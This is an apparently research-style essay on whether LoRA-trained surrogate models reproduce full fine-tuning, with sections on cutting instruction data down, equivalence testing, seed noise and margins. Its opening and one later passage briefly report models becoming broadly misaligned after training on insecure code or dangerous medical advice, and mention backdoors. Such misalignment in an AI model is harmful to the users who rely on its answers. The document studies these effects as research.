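LoRA has been most reliable for detecting large effects of what the training data openly teaches, and for averages over many measurements. With both LoRA and full fine-tuning, training on false facts left readable traces, and training on dangerous medical advice made models broadly misaligned. Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion about pretraining also has some support, because they found the same grouping in fully fine-tuned models, although those models had no LoRA counterparts.

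Conclusions about side effects have carried over less well from LoRA to full fine-tuning. These side effects include how much of its earlier ability a model loses, how much of an old flaw survives, and whether a hidden flaw in the training data spreads to unrelated behaviour. Even a large effect under LoRA may not appear under full fine-tuning. After training on insecure code, a rank-1 LoRA model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, while a model fully fine-tuned on the same data gave almost none.

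LoRA can understate or overstate the effects of full fine-tuning, so a researcher can't treat its results as a lower limit. The results on refusals, toxicity and backdoors are consistent with LoRA understating the effects, but in the insecure-code experiment it changed the model's general behaviour far more than full fine-tuning did. A correction that assumed LoRA was too weak would have made the error in that experiment worse.

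## What is lost when the instruction data is cut down?

The T5 surrogates were trained with LoRA and on less instruction data than Flan-T5. Itzhak and colleagues used a proportional sample of Flan, which kept 350,000 of 15 million examples, or about 2.3%. Such a sample has the same mixture of tasks but far fewer distinct examples of each, and the rarest material can disappear altogether.

### What a 2.3% sample keeps

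Suppose every example has the same chance $p = 350{,}000 / 15{,}000{,}000$ of entering the sample. A part of the collection with $n$ examples then keeps $np$ of them on average, and the chance that it vanishes is $(1-p)^n$:

| Examples in the full collection | Average number kept | Chance of keeping none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 233 | almost zero |
| 1,000 | 23 | almost zero |
| 100 | 2.3 | 9% |
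| 10 | 0.2 | 79% |

A proportional sample keeps nearly all the tasks. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) count 1,836 tasks in *The Flan Collection*, so an average task goes from about 8,200 examples to 190. Keeping most of the tasks may be one reason the T5 surrogates still did fairly well on MMLU. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models on random subsets of the tasks, MMLU accuracy kept rising with the number of tasks for all but the smallest model. The cut mainly hurts small tasks and unusual requests within large ones. A researcher can protect a small task by keeping a minimum number of its examples, but unusual requests within a large task rarely have a label to sample by.

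Drawing the subset at random also adds variation that the seeds don't measure. A part with 1,000 examples could easily keep 14 or 33 of them instead of 23. Itzhak and colleagues' three seeds all used the same instruction data, so averaging over them can't reduce this sampling error. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, drew a new random subset for each of their three runs, so their averages do reduce it.

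A smaller sample can also preserve the proportions of Flan's sources in more than one way. Longpre and colleagues weighted the sources instead of training on them in proportion to their size. They set the weights partly by leaving sources out one at a time and partly by intuition. Without this weighting, a three-billion-parameter T5's score on MMLU fell from 50.3% to 45.4%. A sample that followed the raw number of examples instead of the weights could therefore lower performance by as much as the T5 surrogates' entire 4-point shortfall.

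### Three passes over a small sample

Each T5 surrogate's 16,000 steps covered 1.02 million examples, or 2.9 passes through the sample. Itzhak and colleagues write that they kept Flan-T5's original settings for everything outside their search. If this includes the approximate number of steps, Flan-T5 also saw about a million examples, which is 7% of the collection, and saw most of them only once. (It saw more if Google packed several short examples into each training sequence, a common practice with T5.)

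On that assumption, the surrogate saw about a third as many distinct examples as its reference model, Flan-T5, a much smaller difference than the cut from 15 million to 350,000 suggests. A part of the data with 1,000 examples would be drawn on about 68 times in either training run. Flan-T5 would see 68 different examples, while the surrogate would see 23 about three times each, making it easier to memorise the answers without learning the general skill.

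Repeating examples is probably a poor substitute for adding new ones. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the successor to Tulu-2, describes fine-tuning Llama 3.0 on the Tulu-2 data for different numbers of passes, of which two worked best. In a separate experiment with samples of the Tulu 3 data, average performance kept rising as distinct examples were added, up to the full dataset. LoRA may benefit from a third or fourth pass, as Biderman and colleagues found, but extra passes still don't restore the examples left out of the sample.

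### Is LoRA or the smaller dataset to blame?

The T5 surrogates differ from Flan-T5 in both method and data, so we can't tell how much of their 4-point shortfall on MMLU comes from each. The OLMo surrogates trained on Tulu-2 differed only in method and fell 1 to 2 points short. Subtracting that from 4 would attribute the remaining 2 or 3 points to the data, but only if LoRA lowers T5's score as much as it lowers OLMo's. That may not hold, because the two models have different architectures and their runs used different data and different numbers of steps.

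Separating the causes takes a two-by-two experiment, in which each method trains on each amount of data. Itzhak and colleagues' scores fill two of the four cells:

| | All of Flan | Sample of Flan |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 55% (Flan-T5) | missing |
| LoRA | missing | 51% |

Write $F$ for full fine-tuning and $L$ for LoRA. The cost of LoRA on all the data is $M = F_{\text{all}} - L_{\text{all}}$, and the cost of the smaller dataset under full fine-tuning is $D = F_{\text{all}} - F_{\text{sample}}$. The total shortfall is then

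$$F_{\text{all}} - L_{\text{sample}} = M + D + I$$

where $I$ is the interaction, the part that appears only when the two economies occur together.

Suppose both missing cells turned out to be 52%. Then $M$ and $D$ would each be 3 points and $I$ would be -2. Switching to full fine-tuning or using all the data would each raise the surrogate's score by only 1 point, but doing both would raise it by 4. A researcher who tried the changes separately might conclude that neither mattered much.

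LoRA's limited capacity can produce a negative interaction like this. If a low-rank correction lacks the capacity to learn from the extra data, it loses little when that data is removed. In Baseten's tests, rank 4 fell behind only at 30,000 examples, so someone who tested it on 10,000 or fewer would have seen no loss from using LoRA. Limited capacity is less likely to matter for the T5 surrogates, because by Thinking Machines' rule even rank 64 has ample capacity for a million fresh Flan examples.

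Ghosh and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, on 1,000 and on 25,000 examples from Tulu-2, which comes close to the two-by-two design. On one measure of answer quality, LoRA rose from 3.46 to 3.64 with the extra data and full fine-tuning rose from 2.17 to 2.56, about twice as much. However, the LoRA models were probably undertrained, which may be why they gained less.

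For T5, filling the missing LoRA cell would take fairly little compute because it doesn't require a complete pass through Flan. A run of 16,000 steps that drew fresh examples from the whole collection would take no longer than the existing surrogates did. Comparing the two would show how much performance is lost by training on the smaller sample for the same number of steps. Filling the missing full fine-tuning cell, however, would require all the memory that LoRA was meant to save.

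The interaction is also harder to measure than either main effect, because it combines the random errors of all four cells. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, as they did for T5 trained on Tulu-2, then three seeds per cell give a standard error of

$$\frac{2 \times 1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

so even the interaction of -2 points in the example could be due to chance.

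### Which abilities need more data?

*LIMA* (2023), short for "less is more for alignment", is a well-known early argument for small datasets. According to Ivison and colleagues, it showed that people can prefer a model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples to models trained on noisier datasets ten times as large. This is good evidence that a pretrained model needs few examples to become a pleasant assistant. It is weaker evidence about skills such as mathematics, and about random samples of a large collection, which are not carefully chosen.

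Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, provide a more direct comparison. They trained Llama 3.1-8B on all 940,000 examples of the Tulu 3 data and on a proportional sample of about 100,000:

| Benchmark | Base model | 10% sample | All the data | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.0 | 63.3 | 62.9 | not meaningful |
| IFEval | 12.5 | 66.0 | 74.1 | 87% |
| GSM8K | 50.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 64% |
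| HumanEval | 34.8 | 50.6 | 58.5 | 67% |
| HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 30.6 | 45.4 | 12% |
| TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 465% |

(IFEval tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a word limit. HumanEval+ applies stricter tests to the HumanEval programs, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.)

The two models are almost equal on MMLU, but the one trained on the sample is more than 8 points behind in mathematics. Most of the ability to follow precise instructions comes from the first 10% of the data, while mathematics and programming continue to improve with more data. *Tulu 3* also reports large gains in mathematics (GSM8K) up to the full dataset. It reports that TruthfulQA scores fall as the dataset grows, so the higher score in the table for the model trained on the sample is probably not due to chance. A surrogate trained on a sample can therefore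 look more truthful than its reference model.

The smaller run may also have taken about a tenth as many steps, so these differences could partly reflect shorter training. Itzhak and colleagues trained their T5 surrogates for nearly three passes over the sample, which should have reduced this problem.

### The sample that wins on MMLU

The sample that does worst overall can even score higher on MMLU than a better one. Ivison and colleagues assembled the 5.8 million examples that Tulu-2's developers had before cutting the data down, then fully fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on different subsets of about 326,000. One subset was a balanced sample, with equal numbers of examples from each source where possible. AlpacaEval uses another model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

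| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | Programming | AlpacaEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sample | 52.2 | 18.0 | 25.7 | 33.9 | 44.5 |
| Balanced sample | 51.5 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| Tulu-2, chosen by people | 50.0 | 22.7 | 33.1 | 54.4 | 49.5 |

Training on all 5.8 million examples gave an average of 50.8, which is 6.3 points higher than the proportional sample gave, but the full run was also about 18 times as long. The proportional sample did badly because one source, Open Orca, makes up 71% of the pool. Increasing the proportional sample from 10,000 to 326,000 examples raised MMLU from 46.9 to 52.2 but left mathematics and programming almost unchanged, since few of the added examples covered either.

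Tulu-2's developers had avoided this by sampling very unevenly. They kept less than 1% of Open Orca but nearly all of the small, carefully written collections. They also repeated a set of 14 hard-coded examples ten times. In a proportional sample, that set would have had a 45% chance of being left out entirely.

Proportional sampling doesn't always produce a lower average. In the pool behind Tulu 3, more than half of the examples come from one mathematics collection. Llama 3.1-8B had nearly the same average score when trained on a proportional sample of 939,000 examples (74.6) as on a balanced sample of the same size (74.7). With the proportional sample, it scored 5 points higher in mathematics but 11 points lower in programming. The MMLU scores differed by half a point.

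However, the best-scoring sample may not be the right one for a surrogate. If the reference model trained mostly on Open Orca, a balanced sample would train the surrogate on a different mix of data. Balancing makes sense when the research question concerns a rare part of the data, but it may make scores on other behaviour less faithful.

Automatic selection has the same drawback, because it is meant to improve the model. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that training on a selected 10% of Alpaca-GPT4, a set of answers written by GPT-4, beat training on the full dataset on nearly every evaluation. That improvement would be welcome in a product, but it makes the model a less accurate surrogate for one trained on the full dataset. Selection can also distort a model's abilities. One method in Ivison and colleagues' comparison scores examples by how much the request helps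 a model predict the answer. It raised the AlpacaEval score to 57.4 but cut the score on a reading test to 17.0, compared with 81.5 on that test for the proportional sample.

Random sampling is a stronger choice when the aim is to imitate the full collection. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), the selection method generally beat random subsets of about 8,000 examples by a clear margin, but its advantage was small when the training pool and the target data came from the same collection. This is roughly the case for a surrogate, whose sample is meant to represent the collection it came from.

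### Losing refusals, gaining bad habits

MMLU may not reveal that an entire kind of training data is missing. The *Tulu 3* researchers removed one part of the data at a time and retrained their eight-billion-parameter model:

| Part removed | MMLU | Most relevant score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | |
| Safety data | 62.0 | Safety: 93.1 to 74.7 |
| Mathematics | 62.2 | GSM8K: 76.2 to 64.1 |
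| Synthetic prompts for specific skills | 62.4 | IFEval: 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Real users' conversations | 61.0 | AlpacaEval 2: 12.4 to 7.5 |

Longpre and colleagues found much the same in Flan. When they left out the examples with step-by-step reasoning, the score on reasoning tests fell from 41.4 to 29.1, but the MMLU score fell only from 47.3 to 46.8.

Removing a whole category of instruction data is a more severe cut than keeping a small sample of it. Safety examples make up about 12% of the Tulu 3 data, so even a 2.3% sample would keep roughly 2,600 of them. That may be enough to teach a model to refuse obviously dangerous requests. If a narrower type of refusal had only 100 examples, the sample would keep two or three, which is less likely to be enough.

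Other behaviour needs hardly any data because pretraining has already supplied most of it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, hint-following reached full strength after LoRA training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples. Gupta and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to a few attention heads, the units inside the attention layers. They identified the eight most influential heads in Meta's tuned Llama model, then reset the outputs of the same heads in the small LoRA models to their values without the hint. This reversed 54% to 73% of the switches to the hinted answer, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%.

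Even without further training, the pretrained model followed the hint more often when ordinary dialogue came before the question. On questions where a tuned model had followed the hint, adding eight dialogue turns raised the pretrained model's rate from 22% to 69%. The chat format of these turns seems to matter more than their content. In a separate test on questions the model could answer without a hint, it followed the hint on 46% after turns with chat roles, but on none after the same text without the roles.

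Training examples here seem mainly to activate a mechanism the model already has, so a small sample can produce the behaviour as well as the full dataset can. But a surrogate that reproduces this kind of behaviour may still lack behaviour that has to be learned from many examples. It isn't clear which kind the cognitive biases are. The T5 surrogates reproduced only about a quarter of Flan-T5's shift in belief bias. If a small sample were enough to activate this bias at full strength, LoRA or chance would have to explain the gap.

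### Do small samples rank datasets correctly?

Even if training on a sample lowers every score, it may still show which of two datasets is better. Djuhera and colleagues compared the Tulu 3 data with SmolTalk, a collection of mostly longer conversations, using 10% samples and then the full datasets. Their full-data results for two benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, are identical for every model, apparently by mistake. On the other twelve benchmarks, Llama 3.1-8B scored an average of 1.3 points higher with SmolTalk than with Tulu 3 when trained on the samples, and 1.5 points higher when trained on the full datasets.

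Individual benchmarks were less reliable. The better dataset was the same at both sizes on nine of the twelve, but the order reversed on IFEval, HumanEval and HumanEval+. On HumanEval, SmolTalk led by 1.8 points with the samples, only three problems out of 164, but Tulu 3 led by 4.0 points with all the data, so someone using the small runs to choose a dataset for programming would have chosen the wrong one.

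Small leads are also hard to distinguish from variation between seeds. *Tulu 3* reports that average scores varied by 0.3 points over five seeds for its 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.6 points over three seeds for its 70-billion-parameter model. A 1.3-point lead might therefore be convincing for the smaller model but mean little for the larger one.

The ranking of data selection methods can also change with the size of the pool they choose from. A larger pool contains more good examples, but also more misleading ones. When Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, a method using the text-comparison model NV-Embed averaged 42.7, slightly above the 42.1 of one using an older model, GTR. When they selected the same number from all 5.8 million, GTR averaged 46.4 and NV-Embed 41.6.

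Itzhak and colleagues' comparison of datasets has a related limit, because it used a Flan sample no larger than Tulu-2. This sample may understate how much the full Flan dataset changed Flan-T5. Their finding that instruction data matters less than pretraining therefore applies most directly to datasets of about 350,000 examples.

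## How should a surrogate be tested before it is relied on?

Itzhak and colleagues checked their recipe at the right time, before training most of their surrogates. By the end of an experiment, a researcher has an incentive to find the surrogates acceptable and can easily adjust a threshold until they pass. In a good test, the researcher therefore makes most of the decisions, and ideally publishes them, before seeing any results.

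### Decide what has to carry over

The researcher should first write down whether the surrogate has to match the reference model in capability, behavioural profile or the conclusion it supports. In the bias study, the conclusion that models group by pretraining had to carry over.

The bias study's main claim is that models group by pretraining, so this grouping had to hold under full fine-tuning. The researchers instead checked MMLU accuracy and individual bias scores. Surrogates could pass or fail both checks whether or not they group in the same way as fully fine-tuned models.

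### Choose measures close to the question

Even two benchmarks for the same property can give conflicting results. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the model became less harmful than the original on one set of unsafe requests and more harmful on another. The researcher should therefore test the surrogate with the same prompts and the same evaluator as the main experiment.

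Repeating a measurement doesn't correct a flaw in it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 fine-tuned models lost about 3 points on commonsense questions, which looked like strong evidence of forgetting. When they asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

A surrogate should not be validated on the measure used to tune it. Alderete and colleagues first searched for LoRA's learning rate on their test data and gained 1.0 to 1.3 points. They calculated that choosing the highest-scoring rate on that data could add 1.0 points by luck alone, so they moved the search to separate data. A researcher who tunes the settings on some of the biases has to keep the others for validation.

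### Measure the noise in both methods

The next step is to train with several seeds using LoRA and, if possible, full fine-tuning, because the noise in one method doesn't reliably predict the noise in the other. At conventional learning rates, Alderete and colleagues' LoRA scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across seeds, compared with 0.4 for full fine-tuning. After they tuned the learning rate for each method, the standard deviations were about equal.

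The noise also depends on what is being measured. In some of the fully fine-tuned models, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, while the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged as unsafe had a standard deviation of 13 to 18 points. A test with enough seeds to measure accuracy can therefore have far too few to measure behaviour.

Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Still, they report that this three-seed check overturned five conclusions they had already written down, and they advise running it before any other comparison.

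Full fine-tuning is often too expensive to repeat. For pretraining, where repeated runs are even more expensive, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run. In fine-tuning, this would probably underestimate the noise. The learning rate usually falls close to zero by the end, so the last checkpoints are nearly the same model, and they all share one seed.

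### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two models were the same. Unsurprising data may mean that the models are alike, or that there is too little data to reveal a difference. A researcher who relied on this test could make almost any surrogate pass by collecting less data.

Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is a common mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all on the basis of a non-significant result. Singh reports that among comparisons of older compressed models with their originals, 26.5% showed a significant difference in accuracy, but only 4.9% had enough evidence to conclude that the two models were within 2 points of each other. The remaining 69% were inconclusive.

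A more sensitive significance test doesn't solve this problem. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares models question by question to detect whether compression has reduced accuracy. A researcher can use such a test to reject a surrogate, but not to show that it is good enough.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher declares an equivalence margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that is too small to matter, and then carries out two one-sided tests:

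1. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of $-\Delta$ or lower.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of $\Delta$ or higher.

The models count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, usually at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.) Alderete and colleagues use three verdicts:

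- **Equivalent:** the whole interval is inside the margin.
- **Not equivalent:** the whole interval is outside it.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval crosses a boundary of the margin.

A difference can be statistically significant and still count as equivalent, if it is real but small.

### Where the margin comes from

Whether a surrogate counts as equivalent can depend entirely on the margin. In Alderete and colleagues' first comparison, the interval for full fine-tuning's lead was 1.17 to 2.95 points. With a margin of 1 point the two methods are not equivalent, with 2 the result is inconclusive, and with 3 they are equivalent. Alderete and colleagues had chosen 2 points before any run, because it was about twice the standard error of a single run's score. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had a margin declared in advance.

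The best reason for a margin is practical. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100 mm scale, where the smallest difference that matters is 9 mm because patients say they feel slightly better after a change of that size.

The margin for a surrogate can be set from the comparison it has to preserve. On in-group bias, the OLMo reference model scores 0.45 and Flan-T5 scores 0.90. If each surrogate recipe is off by less than half that gap (0.225), the two models will stay in the right order. On the framing effect, the reference scores are 0.35 and 0.44, so half the gap is only 0.045. A margin of 0.10 would be too wide for ranking the two models on framing, although it might be fine for testing only whether OLMo has a substantial framing effect.

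A margin can also come from measurement, as in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which sets its margin at twice a tolerance estimated from its own data. If there is no better basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference the study could reliably detect with the sample it has the resources to collect. That margin may be very wide, but it lets readers see how little the study can rule out.

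### A worked example: OLMo's framing effect

The three OLMo surrogates trained on Tulu-2 have framing scores of 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60. Their average, 0.527, is about 50% higher than the reference model's score of 0.35. The difference is not significant on an ordinary test (p = 0.23), so anyone who took that to mean the models are the same would accept these surrogates.

For an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, treat the reference score as exact for now. The average difference is 0.177, the standard deviation across seeds is 0.181, and the multiplier for a 90% interval with three runs is 2.92:

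$$0.177 \pm 2.92 \times \frac{0.181}{\sqrt{3}} = 0.177 \pm 0.306$$

The interval, from -0.13 to 0.48, extends beyond the margin on both sides, so the result is inconclusive. The surrogate recipe might produce slightly too little framing or far too much.

This calculation understates the uncertainty, because the reference model also comes from a single noisy training run. If full fine-tuning varies as much as LoRA, the interval widens to about -0.44 to 0.79.

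Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of runs each method would need. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds and the true difference is zero, then

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = 2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \left(\frac{0.18}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 56$$

Here $z_{\alpha}$ corresponds to the 5% level of each test and $z_{\beta/2}$ to 80% power, which is the chance of correctly finding equivalence. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* gives an exact method in place of the approximation, but Lakens's comparison suggests it would add only about one run.

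At five days per run on four GPUs, 56 LoRA runs would take 280 days, and the researcher would need another 56 runs with full fine-tuning. If the true difference is not zero, even more runs would be needed. The estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from only three seeds. The 95% interval for that standard deviation extends from about 0.09, where 16 runs per method would be enough, to above 1, the largest value possible on this scale.

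### Cheaper ways to get an answer

Nobody is likely to train 112 models to validate one bias score. A researcher can avoid most of this training by asking a narrower or less demanding question.

**The aim may be to match one released model**, such as the published OLMo checkpoint, rather than the average result of full fine-tuning. The reference score is then fixed, and 28 surrogate runs are enough. That is still a lot of runs, and the result applies only to that checkpoint.

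**Compare individual items.** If the question is whether one particular surrogate resembles one particular reference model, no further training is necessary. Each framing score is an average over 1,000 test pairs, so the 90% interval for the difference between two models extends at most about 0.07 either way, if the pairs are independent. The surrogates with scores of 0.66 and 0.60 are therefore not equivalent to the reference model at a margin of 0.10. The one with 0.32 is just short of equivalent under these cautious assumptions, and would probably pass if the researcher compared the two models' answers pair by pair. (Five pairs share each scenario, so a proper analysis should allow for that.)

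The same approach works for accuracy. Singh calculates that an MMLU comparison with a margin of 2 points needs about 2,164 questions if one model is right and the other wrong on 14% of questions. That is too few for the stated 80% power, because both one-sided tests have to succeed, and if each succeeds 80% of the time, both succeed only about 60% of the time. Lakens's formula gives about 3,000 questions. Even two models with 47% accuracy and independent mistakes would need only 10,700, and MMLU has over 14,000. The T5 surrogates passed the 85% check, but they are 4 points behind Flan-T5 on MMLU, so they are not equivalent to it within the 2-point margin.

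Models can be compared item by item only if researchers publish each model's answers, and none of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with the answers for the tasks at issue. Singh asks researchers to release these answers and report how many changed, along with the declared margin, the paired test and the necessary sample size.

A test cannot show how another seed would have turned out, no matter how many questions it has. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Its equivalence tests cover 635 rules but only one output from each system per rule, so the intervals leave out variation between repeated outputs.

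**Pooling several measures.** Lakens notes that testing against a narrow margin usually requires combining many studies, and a researcher can combine many biases or base models in the same way. Across all 32 biases, the OLMo surrogates' average score differs from the reference by -0.02, with a 90% interval from -0.07 to 0.03, well inside a margin of 0.10. But the surrogates score far too low on the endowment effect and too high on loss aversion, and such errors cancel in the average. This test can therefore show that the surrogates are not more biased overall, but not that they match the reference on each bias. Testing that would require pooling the sizes of the errors and comparing them with the differences between repeated full fine-tuning runs.

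**A researcher could accept a wider margin.** Doubling the margin cuts the required runs to a quarter, so a margin of 0.20 would require 14 runs per method for the framing effect. The wider margin needs a justification other than fewer runs. For in-group bias, the gap between the reference models justifies a margin of 0.225, and OLMo would then need about a dozen runs per method. T5 would still need about 60 because its in-group scores vary much more between seeds.

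### Check that the test can fail

The researcher should also run the same test, with the same margin, on a control trained on the wrong data. The OLMo models trained on Flan are such a control, and they pass the pooled test too. Their average difference from the reference across the 32 biases is 0.01, with a 90% interval from about -0.02 to 0.04. On the framing effect alone, they are inconclusive, just like the surrogates trained on the right data, so neither test distinguishes the two datasets.

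*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* used a similar control. A system built on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within 5 points, while the best GPT-4.1 system would have needed a margin of 12 points. This is good evidence that the test doesn't pass every system.

A control can also show that a margin is too wide. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through the parts of a language model. All ten pairs of designs were equivalent at a margin of 0.03 in loss, but only five were at 0.02. As a control, the paper uses a different kind of router, whose loss was 0.025 to 0.041 lower than that of the best of these designs. The paper notes that this interval excludes zero, which shows that the difference is real, but an equivalence test compares the interval with the margin. The control clearly fails that test at 0.02, is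 inconclusive at 0.03 and would pass at 0.05, so a margin of 0.05 is too wide to separate it from the other designs.

If the wrong-data control passes, the researcher can look for a measure that separates the datasets, reduce the noise with more seeds, or narrow the margin. Only full fine-tuning on both datasets can show whether the data really makes no difference to the behaviour.

### Fully fine-tune the cell that matters most

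At least one cell of the experiment (one combination of pretrained model and dataset) should also be run with full fine-tuning. The best choice is the cell where a different result would most weaken the conclusion, even if another cell is easier to reproduce.

In the bias study, OLMo trained on Flan is a strong candidate for full fine-tuning because the main claim depends on how this model behaves after the swap. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 already has a fully fine-tuned version, so one new run would allow a first comparison of the two datasets under full fine-tuning. That run should use the same 350,000 Flan examples as the surrogates. Separating the effect of LoRA from that of the smaller dataset would require the full two-by-two design.

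A researcher with enough compute for one full fine-tuning run may still need a surrogate, because a study can require twelve runs, or several seeds for each of twenty datasets. Methods such as ChunkFT make it easier to fit that one run into memory.

One full run can reveal a large error, though it can't establish equivalence on a noisy measure. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, one matched run of each method would have been enough to cast doubt on the LoRA result.

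If even one run is too expensive, a released checkpoint may serve as the reference model, as in the bias study. But released models cover only the combinations someone else chose to train, usually with one seed and sometimes with an incomplete recipe.

Researchers can also compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on a smaller model, where running many seeds is practical. This is a good way to find mistakes in the recipe, but agreement at a small size may not hold at a larger one. In the insecure-code experiment, a check at 7 or 14 billion parameters could easily have missed the disagreement that appeared at 32 billion.

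A researcher with none of these options can still publish a sound result by limiting the claim to models trained with LoRA.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| LoRA models trained on this data show a certain behaviour | Several seeds and a control trained on other data; no reference model |
| This surrogate is as capable as this reference model | An item-level equivalence test on a benchmark that played no part in tuning |
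| This surrogate matches this reference model on one behaviour | An item-level equivalence test on that behaviour, with a margin fixed in advance |
| This recipe reproduces the behavioural profile of full fine-tuning | Several seeds of both methods, a test of the size of the errors, and a wrong-data control that fails it |
| Dataset A has a larger effect than dataset B under full fine-tuning | Several surrogate seeds for each dataset, and a fully fine-tuned model for each, at least one of them new if the other is already public |
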